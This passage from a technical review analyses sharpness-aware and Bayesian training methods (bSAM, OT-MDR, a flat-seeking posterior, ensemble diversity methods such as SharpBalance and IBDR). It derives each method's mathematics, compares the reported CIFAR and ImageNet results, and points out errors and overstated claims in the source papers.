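$$q^*(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)\,e^{-\tau L_S(\theta)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[e^{-\tau L_S(\theta)}\big]$$

If the loss is negative log-likelihood and τ equals the number of training examples N, the exponential is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels, so q* is the ordinary posterior. Substituting log p = log q* + τL_S + log Z into the KL term turns the objective into KL(Q‖q*) − log Z, which is lowest when Q = q*. The Bayesian learner therefore exponentially tilts the prior towards low losses. The KL adversary uses the same algebra with the opposite sign to tilt a distribution towards high losses.

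A point mass has infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior, so the learner can no longer put all the probability on one network. If Q is a Gaussian over one weight, centred on a minimum of curvature h, its variance v adds ½τhv to the expected loss term. The KL term contributes −½log v, which grows without limit as v shrinks. If the prior is wide enough that the other KL terms are negligible, the total is smallest at v = 1/(τh). With τ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.1 at a minimum of curvature 1 and 0.033 at a minimum of curvature 9.

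The ordinary posterior therefore already favours flat minima to some extent. The earlier landscape has two equally deep minima, with curvature 1 at θ = 0 and curvature 9 at θ = 1. The posterior has the same peak height at both, but the peak at the flat minimum is three times as wide, so that peak holds about 75% of the probability.

There is even an adversary hidden in the KL term. Möllenhoff and Khan credit Husain and Knoblauch (2022) with an adversarial interpretation of Bayesian inference, and add that it does not cover methods like SAM. One such interpretation follows from rewriting the divergence as

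$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sup_h\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[h(\theta)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{h(\theta)}\big]\Big\}$$

The adversary chooses an amount h(θ) to add to each network's loss, subject to a penalty that depends on the prior. Its best choice is h = log(q/p), which raises the loss wherever Q has more probability than the prior.

Suppose two networks have equal prior probability and losses of 1 and 2, and τ = 1. The posterior gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. The adversary adds 0.38 to the first loss and subtracts 0.62 from the second, so both networks end up with a loss of 1.38 and the learner gains nothing by shifting probability between them. Putting all the probability on the better network would give a loss of 1 + log 2 = 1.69. Spreading the probability defends against this adversary, but the adversary changes the losses, not the weights, so spreading gives no direct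 protection against small changes to the weights.

### Replacing each loss with the worst nearby loss

*Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks*, which shares its lead author with OT-MDR, adds that protection by changing the loss inside the Bayesian objective:

$$\min_Q\;\Big\{\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\Big[\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\rho}L_S(\theta')\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

The expectation is the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of order infinity around Q, so this is the OT-MDR objective with a KL term added. The paper motivates the change with a PAC-Bayes bound. The solution requires no new work, because the earlier proof holds for any function of θ in place of L_S:

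$$q^{SA}(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\tau\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\rho}L_S(\theta')\Big)$$

In the landscape with two minima, the sharpness-aware posterior lowers the share of the probability near the sharp minimum from 25% to about 0.3% when τ = 100 and ρ = 0.1.

The posterior also narrows around the flat minimum, where its standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.07. The worst nearby loss there is ½(|θ| + 0.1)², which rises steeply as soon as θ leaves the centre. A user who reads the posterior's width as uncertainty would therefore conclude that there is less uncertainty after the change, although the data are the same.

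The paper also calls the exponential a "sharpness-aware likelihood", which uses "likelihood" loosely. The worst nearby network depends on the whole training set, so the probability of one label given θ depends on all the other examples. Ordinary Bayesian updating reaches the same posterior whether it takes in examples one at a time or all at once. Here, each new example can change the worst nearby network, and therefore the probabilities of the earlier labels.

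#### The Gaussian training step

For a large network, the closed form is as hard to sample from as any other posterior. The paper therefore fits a Gaussian with means μ and standard deviations σ, as in ordinary variational inference (the name for fitting a simple distribution to a posterior by optimisation). Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw standard Gaussian noise κ and form the network θ = μ + σκ.
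2. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at θ and move the mean to μ′ = μ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at μ′ + σκ, with the same noise, and use it to update μ.

Since σ and κ stay fixed, moving the mean by a vector moves the drawn network by the same vector. The adversary therefore responds after the draw and can push each network in a different direction, as the objective allows.

The printed objective for this step omits the KL term, and the paper explains how to update μ but not σ. An implementation that learns σ has to restore the KL term, because gradient descent on the expected loss alone would keep shrinking σ towards zero. Near a minimum of curvature h, the gradient of that loss with respect to σ is hσ.

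A second version, called the geometry version, multiplies each component of g by |μ|/σ before rescaling the step to length ρ. The adversary then concentrates on weights whose posterior mean is large relative to their standard deviation. (The paper derives this from a stretched ball, but the longest step allowed in that ball is not generally of length ρ. The printed formula gets the direction right and the length wrong.)

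#### What the flat versions gain

Most of the experiments add SAM's uphill move to existing ways of obtaining a distribution over networks, rather than using this Gaussian step. SWAG, for instance, fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, and its flat version does the same when training with SAM. Flat SGLD adds noise to SAM's updates and keeps some of the networks along the way. MC-Dropout switches off random units both in training and when it averages predictions, and its flat version trains with SAM.

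On CIFAR-100, the changes from each original method to its flat version were:

| Network | Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-164 | MC-Dropout | 79.50 → 81.06 | 0.9162 → 0.7027 | 0.0993 → 0.0514 |
| PreResNet-164 | SGLD | 80.13 → 80.82 | 0.7604 → 0.7276 | 0.1161 → 0.1085 |
| PreResNet-164 | SWAG | 79.90 → 80.93 | 0.6595 → 0.6704 | 0.0587 → 0.0350 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MC-Dropout | 82.30 → 83.24 | 0.6500 → 0.6144 | 0.0574 → 0.0250 |
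| WideResNet-28-10 | SGLD | 81.38 → 82.12 | 0.7123 → 0.6722 | 0.0958 → 0.0820 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | SWAG | 82.23 → 83.57 | 0.6078 → 0.5757 | 0.0113 → 0.0196 |

Accuracy rises in every row, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, but the other scores are less consistent. SWAG's NLL gets worse on PreResNet-164 by more than the spread across the three seeds, and its calibration error gets worse on the WideResNet. The abstract's claim that the flat versions win "in all metrics of interest" is therefore too strong.

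The gains in accuracy on ImageNet are much smaller. Flat SWAG raises DenseNet-161 from 78.59% to 78.70% and ResNet-152 from 79.08% to 79.17%. The DenseNet-161 gain is about 55 of the 50,000 validation images, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Calibration improves more clearly for SWAG-Diag, a version of SWAG that ignores correlations between weights. Its ECE falls from 0.0459 to 0.0194 on DenseNet-161. These runs started from pretrained networks and lasted only ten epochs, so SAM had little time to move the weights away from their pretrained values.

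The SWAG scores, and all the MC-Dropout scores except the one for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, come from the original SWAG paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap in scores. The SGLD runs are a fairer comparison because both versions used the same set-up. But flat SGLD took 233 seconds per epoch on the WideResNet, compared with 110 for ordinary SGLD, and the paper doesn't report a longer run of ordinary SGLD.

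It is also unclear whether flatness produced the gains. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the paper reports that the logarithm of the largest curvature falls from 4.17 to 4.08 for SWAG and from 3.34 to 2.83 for SGLD. If these are natural logarithms, the curvature itself falls by 9% and 40%. Yet accuracy rises by 1.3 points for SWAG and only 0.7 for SGLD. If lower curvature were the main cause, one would expect SGLD to gain more.

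### From an expected loss to a maximum loss

The sharpness-aware posterior inserts SAM's maximum directly into the Bayesian objective. Möllenhoff and Khan instead derive a similar maximum from the expected loss, using the Fenchel biconjugate, a construction from convex analysis. The biconjugate of a function is the highest convex function that never exceeds it. Its value at each point is the greatest height reached there by any plane that never rises above the function.

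To apply this to Gaussians, we describe each Gaussian Q by its averages of θ and ‖θ‖². We write L for the weighted training loss τL_S. Möllenhoff and Khan take the biconjugate of the expected negative loss. With the signs flipped, this means finding the lowest plane that stays above the expected loss E_Q[L].

In these coordinates, the height of a plane is the average of some quadratic function of θ under Q. A plane above the expected loss is thus a bowl whose average is at least the average loss, for every Gaussian. A very narrow Gaussian tests the bowl at practically a single point, so the bowl must lie above the loss everywhere. A bowl of curvature 1/σ² centred at m clears the loss once one raises it by the largest amount by which the loss exceeds it. The lowest average that such a bowl can have is an upper bound on the expected loss:

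$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\min_{m,\sigma}\Big\{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\|\theta-m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\sup_\epsilon\Big[L(m+\epsilon)-\frac{\|\epsilon\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]\Big\}$$

The supremum acts as an adversary that is penalized for moving away from m. It appears only because the bowl must lie above even the highest parts of the loss.

The bound can also be read in terms of Wasserstein balls, although Möllenhoff and Khan do not present it that way. E_Q‖θ − m‖² is the squared order-2 distance between Q and a point mass at m. With 1/(2σ²) as the penalty on movement, the minimum over σ is the dual from the earlier discussion of Wasserstein balls. So the right-hand side is the worst expected loss in the smallest order-2 ball around m that contains Q, for the best choice of m. It can be infinite for a deep ReLU network. Möllenhoff and Khan assume that some quadratic lies above the loss, and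 when this assumption fails, they suggest restricting the search to a neighbourhood of the current weights.

The bound can be very loose. For the loss ½(θ₁² + 25θ₂²) and a Gaussian centred at zero with variance v in both directions, the expected loss is 13v. The bowl must have the same curvature in both directions, so its curvature must be 25 and the bound is 25v. With D weights, the expected loss is ½v times the sum of the curvatures, while the bound is ½v times D times the largest curvature. In a WideResNet whose curvatures sum to 50 times the largest one, as supposed earlier, the bound would be about 730,000 times the expected loss.

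Möllenhoff and Khan compared the two objectives on a logistic regression with two weights and found very similar posteriors. They used Gaussians with a full covariance matrix, which let the bowl have a different curvature in each direction and so match a quadratic loss exactly. The test therefore provides little evidence about the single-variance Gaussian in their link to SAM.

#### What Theorem 2 establishes

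The next step is to put the bound into the Bayesian objective in place of the expected loss. For any m and σ, the best Q is then a Gaussian that one can write down, and the remaining problem is to minimise

$$\sup_\epsilon\Big[L(m+\epsilon)-\frac{\|\epsilon\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]+\frac{\delta'}{2}\|m\|^2-\frac D2\log(\sigma^2\delta')$$

where δ′ depends on σ and the prior. The second term is ordinary weight decay. The last one rewards a wide posterior, and the supremum pushes back, because a larger σ makes the adversary's moves cheaper. If σ is fixed, what remains is SAM with a price on distance instead of a hard limit.

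According to Theorem 2, for every radius ρ and weight decay in SAM, some σ and δ′ give this problem the same minimisers as SAM. The theorem assumes that SAM's worst perturbation has the full length ρ at a stationary point. The proof compares the conditions under which neither player gains from a small move. SAM's perturbation must be the gradient at the perturbed weights, scaled to length ρ, and the penalised adversary's must be σ² times that gradient. The two perturbations are equal if σ² is ρ divided by the gradient's length.

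The proof covers fewer cases than the theorem. It matches stationary points, not minimisers, and the σ it needs depends on the solution, so two solutions of the same SAM problem may need different values. It also does not cover simple minima such as that of the loss ½θ². SAM's objective is lowest there at θ = 0, where the adversary can move to ρ or −ρ. The gradient is non-zero at both points, so θ = 0 is not stationary when either move is held fixed, and the proof's condition fails. The theorem's conclusion still holds in this case because the penalised objective is also lowest at zero for any σ below 1.

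The landscape with two minima suggests that ρ and σ play different roles, although Möllenhoff and Khan conclude that their roles are exactly the same. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's loss is 0.005 at the flat minimum and 0.045 at the sharp one. If the adversary's moves are instead penalised with σ = 0.3, the loss is zero at both minima, because the penalty for moving away from either exceeds the resulting increase in loss. At σ = 0.5, the loss is still zero at the flat minimum but rises to 0.625 at the sharp one. A fixed σ thus sets a threshold on curvature, whereas the loss under a fixed ρ grows in proportion to curvature.

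### Learning a variance for each weight

In this reading, SAM fixes the posterior's variance in advance. Möllenhoff and Khan therefore designed bSAM to learn the variance. It uses a Gaussian with mean ω and variance 1/(Ns) for each weight, where s is a running estimate. The updates resemble those of Adam, a common optimiser that gives each weight its own step size:

1. Draw a network from the Gaussian and compute the batch gradient g there.
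2. Go back to the mean and move each weight by ρg/s, using that weight's own g and s.
3. Compute the gradient at this perturbed mean, without the noise.
4. Move s a little towards √s·|g| + δ + γ, where δ is the weight decay and γ a damping constant.
5. Update ω with a running average of the gradients from step 3, plus weight decay, divided by s.

Like SAM, bSAM takes two gradients per step, but its perturbation is largest in the directions where the posterior is widest. At the point (1, 0.2) on the loss ½(θ₁² + 25θ₂²), the gradient is (1, 5). If gradients stay near these values and damping is negligible, s settles at (1, 25). With ρ = 0.1, bSAM moves the mean by (0.1, 0.02) and raises the loss from 1.00 to 1.21. SAM moves it by (0.020, 0.098), mostly in the sharp direction, and raises the loss to 1.63.

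bSAM does nearly the opposite of the geometry version described above. If two weights have equal means and gradients, but the first has one tenth the standard deviation of the second, the geometry version moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, whereas bSAM moves it one hundredth as far. Both methods mostly improved accuracy in their own experiments, so those gains do not show which weights the adversary should perturb.

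#### How much of the variance is learned

According to the theory, step 4 should include a factor of √N. Möllenhoff and Khan dropped it because the method worked better without it. Where damping is negligible, omitting it makes the variance N times as large, or 50,000 times as large for CIFAR.

The damping constant in the printed algorithm is 0.1, so a weight with small gradients ends up with s ≈ 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.014 on CIFAR. To halve that standard deviation, the weight's batch gradients would need an average magnitude of about 0.47, which few weights in a large network are likely to reach. With these settings, most weights may have nearly the same learned variance, set by the damping constant.

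#### Results and where they come from

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over five seeds, the scores were:

| | Ordinary SGD | SAM | bSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.54 | 78.74 | 80.22 |
| NLL | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.0501 | 0.0445 | 0.0311 |

bSAM does not always lead. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, SAM reaches 92.29% accuracy and bSAM 92.16%, although bSAM cuts the calibration error from 0.0266 to 0.0057. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, a version of SAM built on Adam is better calibrated than bSAM (an error of 0.0166 against 0.0258) but less accurate. Möllenhoff and Khan also chose each method's settings by validation accuracy and report scores on the validation set, which probably makes all the results look slightly better than they are.

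Several tests help explain bSAM's gains. The results below are for ResNet-20 without data augmentation. Removing the noise from step 1 lowers bSAM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.64% to 60.30%. SAM reaches 58.58%, so the noise accounts for more than half of bSAM's lead. This is surprising because the noise only changes the direction of the perturbation and the estimate s, and never enters the gradient that updates the mean.

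Much of the improvement in calibration comes from averaging predictions. On CIFAR-10, bSAM's mean network has an ECE of 0.0538, compared with 0.0710 for SAM. Averaging the predictions of eight sampled networks lowers it to 0.0212, and averaging 2,048 lowers it to 0.0173. Accuracy barely changes, from 88.34% to 88.63%. Deploying only the mean network avoids running several networks for each prediction, but loses most of the improvement in calibration.

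Möllenhoff and Khan also varied how many parts they split each batch into, using a separate perturbation for each part. On CIFAR-100, going from one part to sixteen raised bSAM's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.3% and SAM's from 55.9% to 59.5%. bSAM without splitting beat even SAM with sixteen parts, which is good evidence that its lead over SAM does not depend on splitting. However, splitting loosens the bound behind bSAM, and Möllenhoff and Khan acknowledge that their theory does not explain why splitting helps.

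*Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* compares flat SWAG with bSAM on ResNet-18, using bSAM scores from Möllenhoff and Khan. On CIFAR-100, flat SWAG is slightly more accurate (80.74% against 80.22%), with a lower ECE (0.0243 against 0.0310) and a marginally higher NLL. bSAM is designed to learn the variance, but the paper describes it as keeping the variance fixed, which is true of SAM in Theorem 2.

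### OT-MDR on a Gaussian posterior

Nguyen and colleagues use the same two-move procedure for a Gaussian posterior as for a single network. They draw one network, θ = μ + σκ, and start K particles from it. The particles' uphill moves change the mean μ and leave σ and κ fixed. They then update μ with the average of the particles' final gradients and σ with the gradient at the unperturbed network.

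The adversary therefore affects σ only indirectly, by changing where μ goes. If the loss near μ is quadratic, the unperturbed gradient pushes σ down in proportion to the curvature, as in ordinary variational training. The printed update for σ also has no KL term. The experiments build on SGVB, a standard variational method whose objective includes that term, so the released code may include it too.

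The adversary also moves the weights farther than the radius ρ, because the printed formulas give each layer its own perturbation of length ρ. In a network with 20 weight matrices, the first move has a total length of √20·ρ, or about 4.5ρ, before any noise. A developer who copies the radius from a single-network run would get a much longer perturbation than in that run.

For Gaussian posteriors, the procedures differ as follows:

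| | Sharpness-aware posterior | bSAM | OT-MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the uphill gradient comes from | A drawn network | A drawn network | A drawn network, then the moved one |
| What the adversary perturbs | The drawn network, through its mean | The mean network | The drawn network, through its mean |
| Size of the move | One step of length ρ | ρg/s for each weight | Two steps per layer, the second twice as long, plus noise |
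| Held fixed during the move | σ and the draw κ | The variances; the draw is discarded | σ and the draw κ |
| How the spread changes | Update not specified | Running average of gradient sizes at the drawn network | Gradient at the unperturbed drawn network |

None of these methods lets the adversary choose a new variance directly. In principle, this does not restrict the adversary in the sharpness-aware posterior and OT-MDR, because it moves each drawn network separately and can widen the distribution by pushing the networks apart. In bSAM, the adversary attacks only the network at the centre, so step 3 does not check whether the loss is flat around the other networks in the posterior.

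OT-MDR and the sharpness-aware posterior use identical SGVB baseline scores, which allows a direct comparison of accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | SGVB | Sharpness-aware | With geometry | OT-MDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet10 | 80.52 | 80.60 | 82.05 | 81.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 86.74 | 87.01 | 86.80 | 87.55 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet10 | 54.40 | 54.53 | 55.53 | 55.33 |

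OT-MDR beats the plain one-step adversary in all three rows, but the geometry version beats OT-MDR in two of them. In the first row, OT-MDR's NLL is slightly worse than the baseline's (0.81 against 0.78), although Nguyen and colleagues say it wins on all metrics. Its accuracy gain of 0.74 points in that row is also well within the noise, since the baseline's standard deviation is 2.10 points across three seeds.

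The corresponding figure for OT-MDR is only 0.06, and its accuracies in the other two rows are similarly steady. Steadier training would be an advantage, but no other method in the comparison is nearly as consistent, so it is worth first checking whether the two papers measured the spread in the same way.

SGVB's poor performance is a bigger concern. Even with OT-MDR, the ResNet18 reaches only 87.55% on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet18 trained without any Bayesian method reaches 94.76% in Möllenhoff and Khan's experiments. Local reparameterisation, a known refinement of SGVB, makes the gradients less noisy by sampling each layer's outputs instead of its weights. *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that this refinement raises the ResNet10's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.52% to 84.98%, three times the gain from the best adversary in the table.

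### Flat solutions without an adversary

Variational training may already find flat minima. Its expected loss penalizes the sum of the curvatures, weighted by the variances, and the noise in its gradients also affects where training can settle. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, including Möllenhoff and Khan, study the second effect in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025). They show that variational learning can find even flatter solutions than gradient descent, and that the posterior covariance and the number of networks sampled per step control how flat these solutions are. They derive the result for a quadratic loss, then extend it to deep networks.

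The edge of stability is the curvature above which gradient descent moves away from a minimum. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the distance from a minimum of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows once h exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum of curvature above 20.

One can see how sampling lowers this limit from a single step on a quadratic loss. Suppose the mean is a distance d from the minimum, the posterior variance is v, and the learner averages the gradients of S sampled networks. The expected loss at the mean then falls on the next step only if

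$$h\;<\;\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+v/(Sd^2)}$$

With d = 0.1 and v = 0.01, the limit drops from 20 to 10 for one sample, and to 16 for four. A wider posterior or fewer samples make it harder to approach a sharp minimum. On an exactly quadratic loss, where the curvature is the same everywhere, the mean would hover around the minimum. A network's curvature varies, so the same jitter can move the weights to a flatter region.

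This changes what one should demand of an adversarial method. Ghosh and colleagues compare variational learning with gradient descent, so their result does not show that it matches SAM. The experiments by Möllenhoff and Khan offer a more direct comparison, because they include VOGN, a variational method that has no adversary. These are the scores for the ResNet-20 without data augmentation:

| Dataset | Measure | SGD | SAM | VOGN | bSAM |
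|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 86.55 | 87.49 | 87.30 | 88.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.0839 | 0.0710 | 0.0315 | 0.0163 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | 55.82 | 58.58 | 59.83 | 62.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | NLL | 1.91 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 0.1695 | 0.0989 | 0.0756 | 0.0311 |

VOGN roughly matches SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and beats it on CIFAR-100. Its NLL and ECE are better on both, but VOGN averages 32 sampled networks while SAM uses one, and averaging alone improves those scores considerably. bSAM is more accurate than VOGN by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. This is the best evidence here that an adversary contributes something beyond good variational training, although bSAM also estimates the variances differently.

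There is no such evidence for OT-MDR or the sharpness-aware posterior, because their Gaussian versions were compared only with SGVB. A convincing test would add their uphill moves to VOGN or a newer variational optimiser, then compare the result with the original optimiser, given the same training time and a tuned posterior variance. If tuning the variance made the original optimiser perform as well, a developer could skip the adversary and its extra gradients.

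## Training an ensemble against the adversary

When the centre distribution is an ensemble of M networks and the adversary has a fixed ball of radius ρ around each one, the OT-MDR objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\max_{\|\epsilon_m\|\le\rho}L_S(\theta_m+\epsilon_m)$$

Each term involves only one network, so the problem splits into M separate copies of the SAM problem. M copies of the best single network are therefore optimal, and they remain optimal at a finite order, where the members share one budget.

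In practice the members do differ, because each starts from its own random weights. OT-MDR adds some randomness during training: each member has its own particles, with their own batch splits and noise, and otherwise trains as a single network would. Nguyen and colleagues rely on these splits and this noise for diversity and use no term that rewards it. (Their printed formula starts every member's first uphill move from θ. It should start from that member's own weights, θ_m.)

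### Why members should differ

For the Brier score, the benefit of averaging has an exact formula. Let p_m be the probabilities that member m predicts, p̄ their average over the members, and y the correct label, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$\|\bar p-y\|^2=\frac1M\sum_m\|p_m-y\|^2-\frac1M\sum_m\|p_m-\bar p\|^2$$

The ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores minus the spread of their predictions. For example, in a two-label problem, two members that assign the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.02 and 0.98, an average of 0.50. The spread is 0.18, so the averaged prediction scores 0.32. Averaging two identical members would not improve the score, because their predictions have no spread.

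Accuracy benefits in a similar way when members make different mistakes. If three networks are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they all fail on the same images. The worst-case objective depends only on the members' own losses, so training can lower those losses while shrinking the spread, without any penalty.

### OT-MDR ensembles on CIFAR

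Nguyen and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble, including one that mixes a ResNet18, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet. The accuracies, in per cent, and calibration errors were:

| Dataset | Ensemble | Ordinary SGD | SAM | OT-MDR | ECE, SAM | ECE, OT-MDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Five ResNet10 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 0.050 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three ResNet18 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
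| CIFAR-10 | Mixed | 92.6 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | Five ResNet10 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 0.136 | 0.043 |
| CIFAR-100 | Three ResNet18 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 0.127 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 0.142 | 0.047 |

OT-MDR beats SAM in five rows of the table and ties with it in the first. The table doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated runs, and this comparison has the same confounds as the single-network one: the longer uphill moves, the noise and the extra training time.

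A result from the same paper makes these figures harder to interpret. In the experiment that follows Möllenhoff and Khan's set-up, a single ResNet18 trained with OT-MDR reaches 81.2% on CIFAR-100 and 96.6% on CIFAR-10, while the ensemble of three reaches 81.0% and 96.2%. The training recipe apparently mattered more than two additional networks, so a developer should tune one network before training three.

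The Brier score of 0.059 printed for the five ResNet10 networks on CIFAR-100 cannot be right. The more accurate ResNet18 ensemble scores 0.268. When a classifier gives a wrong label the highest probability, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the Brier score for that example is at least 0.5. The ResNet10 ensemble is wrong on 20.9% of the images, so its score must be at least 0.104. Dividing by the number of labels would not explain the figure, since it would make the score far smaller. The paper prints the same number for the ResNet18 ensemble on CIFAR-10, where it is plausible, so the CIFAR-100 entry may be a copying error.

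The calibration gains also need checking. In 14 of the 15 baseline results for CIFAR-10, the ECE is within half a percentage point of the error rate. A model that was almost 100% confident in every answer would show this pattern. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, often corrects such overconfidence with very little computation. Only comparing the two ensembles after applying temperature scaling to both would show how much the adversary improves calibration.

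### Flatter members agree more

SAM may also remove differences between ensemble members that ordinary training would leave. Bui, Vo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diversity-Aware Agnostic Ensemble of Sharpness Minimizers* that a SAM step approximately minimises the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. If two members start close together and use the same batch, their uphill moves lead to similar networks, so they receive similar updates and may end in the same flat region. This is only an intuition. Ordinary training on shared batches has a similar tendency, and networks with separate random starts are rarely close together.

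Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* by training ensembles of three ResNet18 networks with SAM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, using a different radius for each ensemble. They computed two ratios. The first is the rate at which pairs of members disagree, divided by the average member's error. For example, two networks that are each wrong on 20% of images and disagree on 15% score 0.75. The second, the ensemble improvement rate, is the share of the average member's error that averaging the members' predictions removes.

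As sharpness fell, each member became more accurate on corrupted test images, but disagreement and the improvement rate both fell. Two other measures of diversity, the variance of the predictions and the KL divergence between them, also fell on CIFAR-10. Better networks disagree less because they make fewer mistakes, but dividing disagreement by the error rate largely corrects for this, which makes the fall in that ratio particularly informative. The trade-off was steeper in narrow networks and in heavily pruned ones.

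Lu and colleagues also prove a version of the trade-off for linear models with Gaussian data and a quadratic loss. Their formula for diversity measures how much of the random starting point remains after k steps. Along a direction of curvature h, each SAM step multiplies the difference between two members by

$$1-\eta h(1+\rho h)$$

in a version of SAM whose uphill move is ρ times the gradient. With η = 0.1 and h = 5, the factor is 0.5 without an adversary and 0.25 with ρ = 0.1. After three steps, 12.5% of the difference remains in the first case and 1.6% in the second. But if training continued, that difference would vanish either way. The theorem therefore describes how quickly members converge to a common solution, whereas members of a deep ensemble can settle in different minima. The measurements are better evidence for the trade-off than the proof.

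An ensemble can also be more accurate despite a lower improvement rate. Suppose SAM cuts the average member's error from 20% to 16% and the improvement rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The ensemble's error still falls, from 15% to 13.6%. In the CIFAR table above, the SAM ensemble beats the ordinary one in all six rows, by 0.3 to 3.8 points, so the members' gains in accuracy outweighed any loss of diversity.

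### Ways to restore the differences

SharpBalance, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, applies SAM to different training examples for each member:

1. For each member and each training example, compute the squared length of the gradient of that example's loss.
2. List the examples with the largest values for each member.
3. Train each member with SAM on the examples in the *other* members' lists, and in the ordinary way on the rest.

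This adds about 1% to the training time of a SAM ensemble. It outperformed ordinary and SAM ensembles across the three datasets, and its lead grew with the severity of corruption in the test images. It also outperformed an ensemble whose members used SAM with different radii.

Lu and colleagues describe the examples in these lists as sharp, but the gradient is also large whenever a prediction is badly wrong, so the lists may consist largely of difficult images. If all members find the same images difficult, their lists coincide and SharpBalance treats all members alike. The supporting theorem covers a simpler case, in which each member trains only on one random part of the data, so random lists would be a useful control.

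Another option is to train on the averaged prediction directly, so that each member's gradient depends on the other members' predictions. Bui and colleagues added the ensemble's loss, with weight γ, to each member's own loss. On CIFAR-100, accuracy and calibration were best at γ = 0.1 and worsened as γ increased, with accuracy varying by more than 1.8 points. A likely reason is that strong members reduce the gradient that weak ones receive from the ensemble's loss. If three members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63. With negative log-likelihood, the weak member's gradient from the averaged prediction's loss is then only about one nineteenth as large as the gradient from its own loss.

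Their full method, DASH, adds a second component to the uphill move that makes a member's predictions differ more from those of the others. To a first approximation, the next downhill step then favours weights where reducing the loss also increases the disagreement. DASH compares only the probabilities of wrong labels. Suppose three members each give "cat" 0.4 for a picture of a cat and put the other 0.6 on "dog", "fox" and "hare" respectively. Every member is wrong, but their average gives "cat" 0.4 and each other label 0.2, so the ensemble is right. Bui and colleagues report gains of up to 6%, with the largest for ensembles that mix architectures.

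### A joint loss and a learned price

Pham and colleagues put the interaction into the loss itself. Their method, Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness or IBDR, trains K particles on

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell(\theta_i;x,y)+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{div}}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K;x,y)$$

The divergence term ℓ_div is the squared volume spanned by K vectors, one per particle. Each vector contains the particle's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. For two particles, ℓ_div is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both particles distribute probability over the wrong labels in the same proportions, and 1 if they assign probability to entirely different wrong labels.

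Pham and colleagues want to maximise the volume, but their printed formula adds it, with a positive α, to a loss that the learner minimises. An implementation needs to subtract the volume term in the learner's step to encourage diversity.

The divergence term also has no effect when there are only two labels. With one wrong label, every scaled vector is the number 1, so the volume is zero whatever the networks predict. The volume is also zero whenever there are more particles than wrong labels.

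IBDR keeps the price λ from the dual and learns it during training. The objective, leaving out a penalty that keeps the particles near the prior, is

$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_i\max_{\theta_i'}\big\{\ell(\theta_i')+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{div}}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})-\lambda c(\theta_i,\theta_i')\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

where θ₋ᵢ stands for the other particles, c for the cost of a move, and μᵢ for the mean of the Gaussian that produces particle i. The slope in λ is ρ minus the average cost of the moves. If the particles move too far, the price therefore rises, and if they leave part of the budget unused, it falls. Each training step goes as follows:

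1. Draw each particle from its Gaussian, whose standard deviation stays fixed at 0.1.
2. Move each particle one gradient step uphill on its own loss plus the divergence term, holding the others still.
3. Adjust λ according to the average cost of the moves, and reset it to zero if it turns negative.
4. Update each mean with the gradient at the moved particle.

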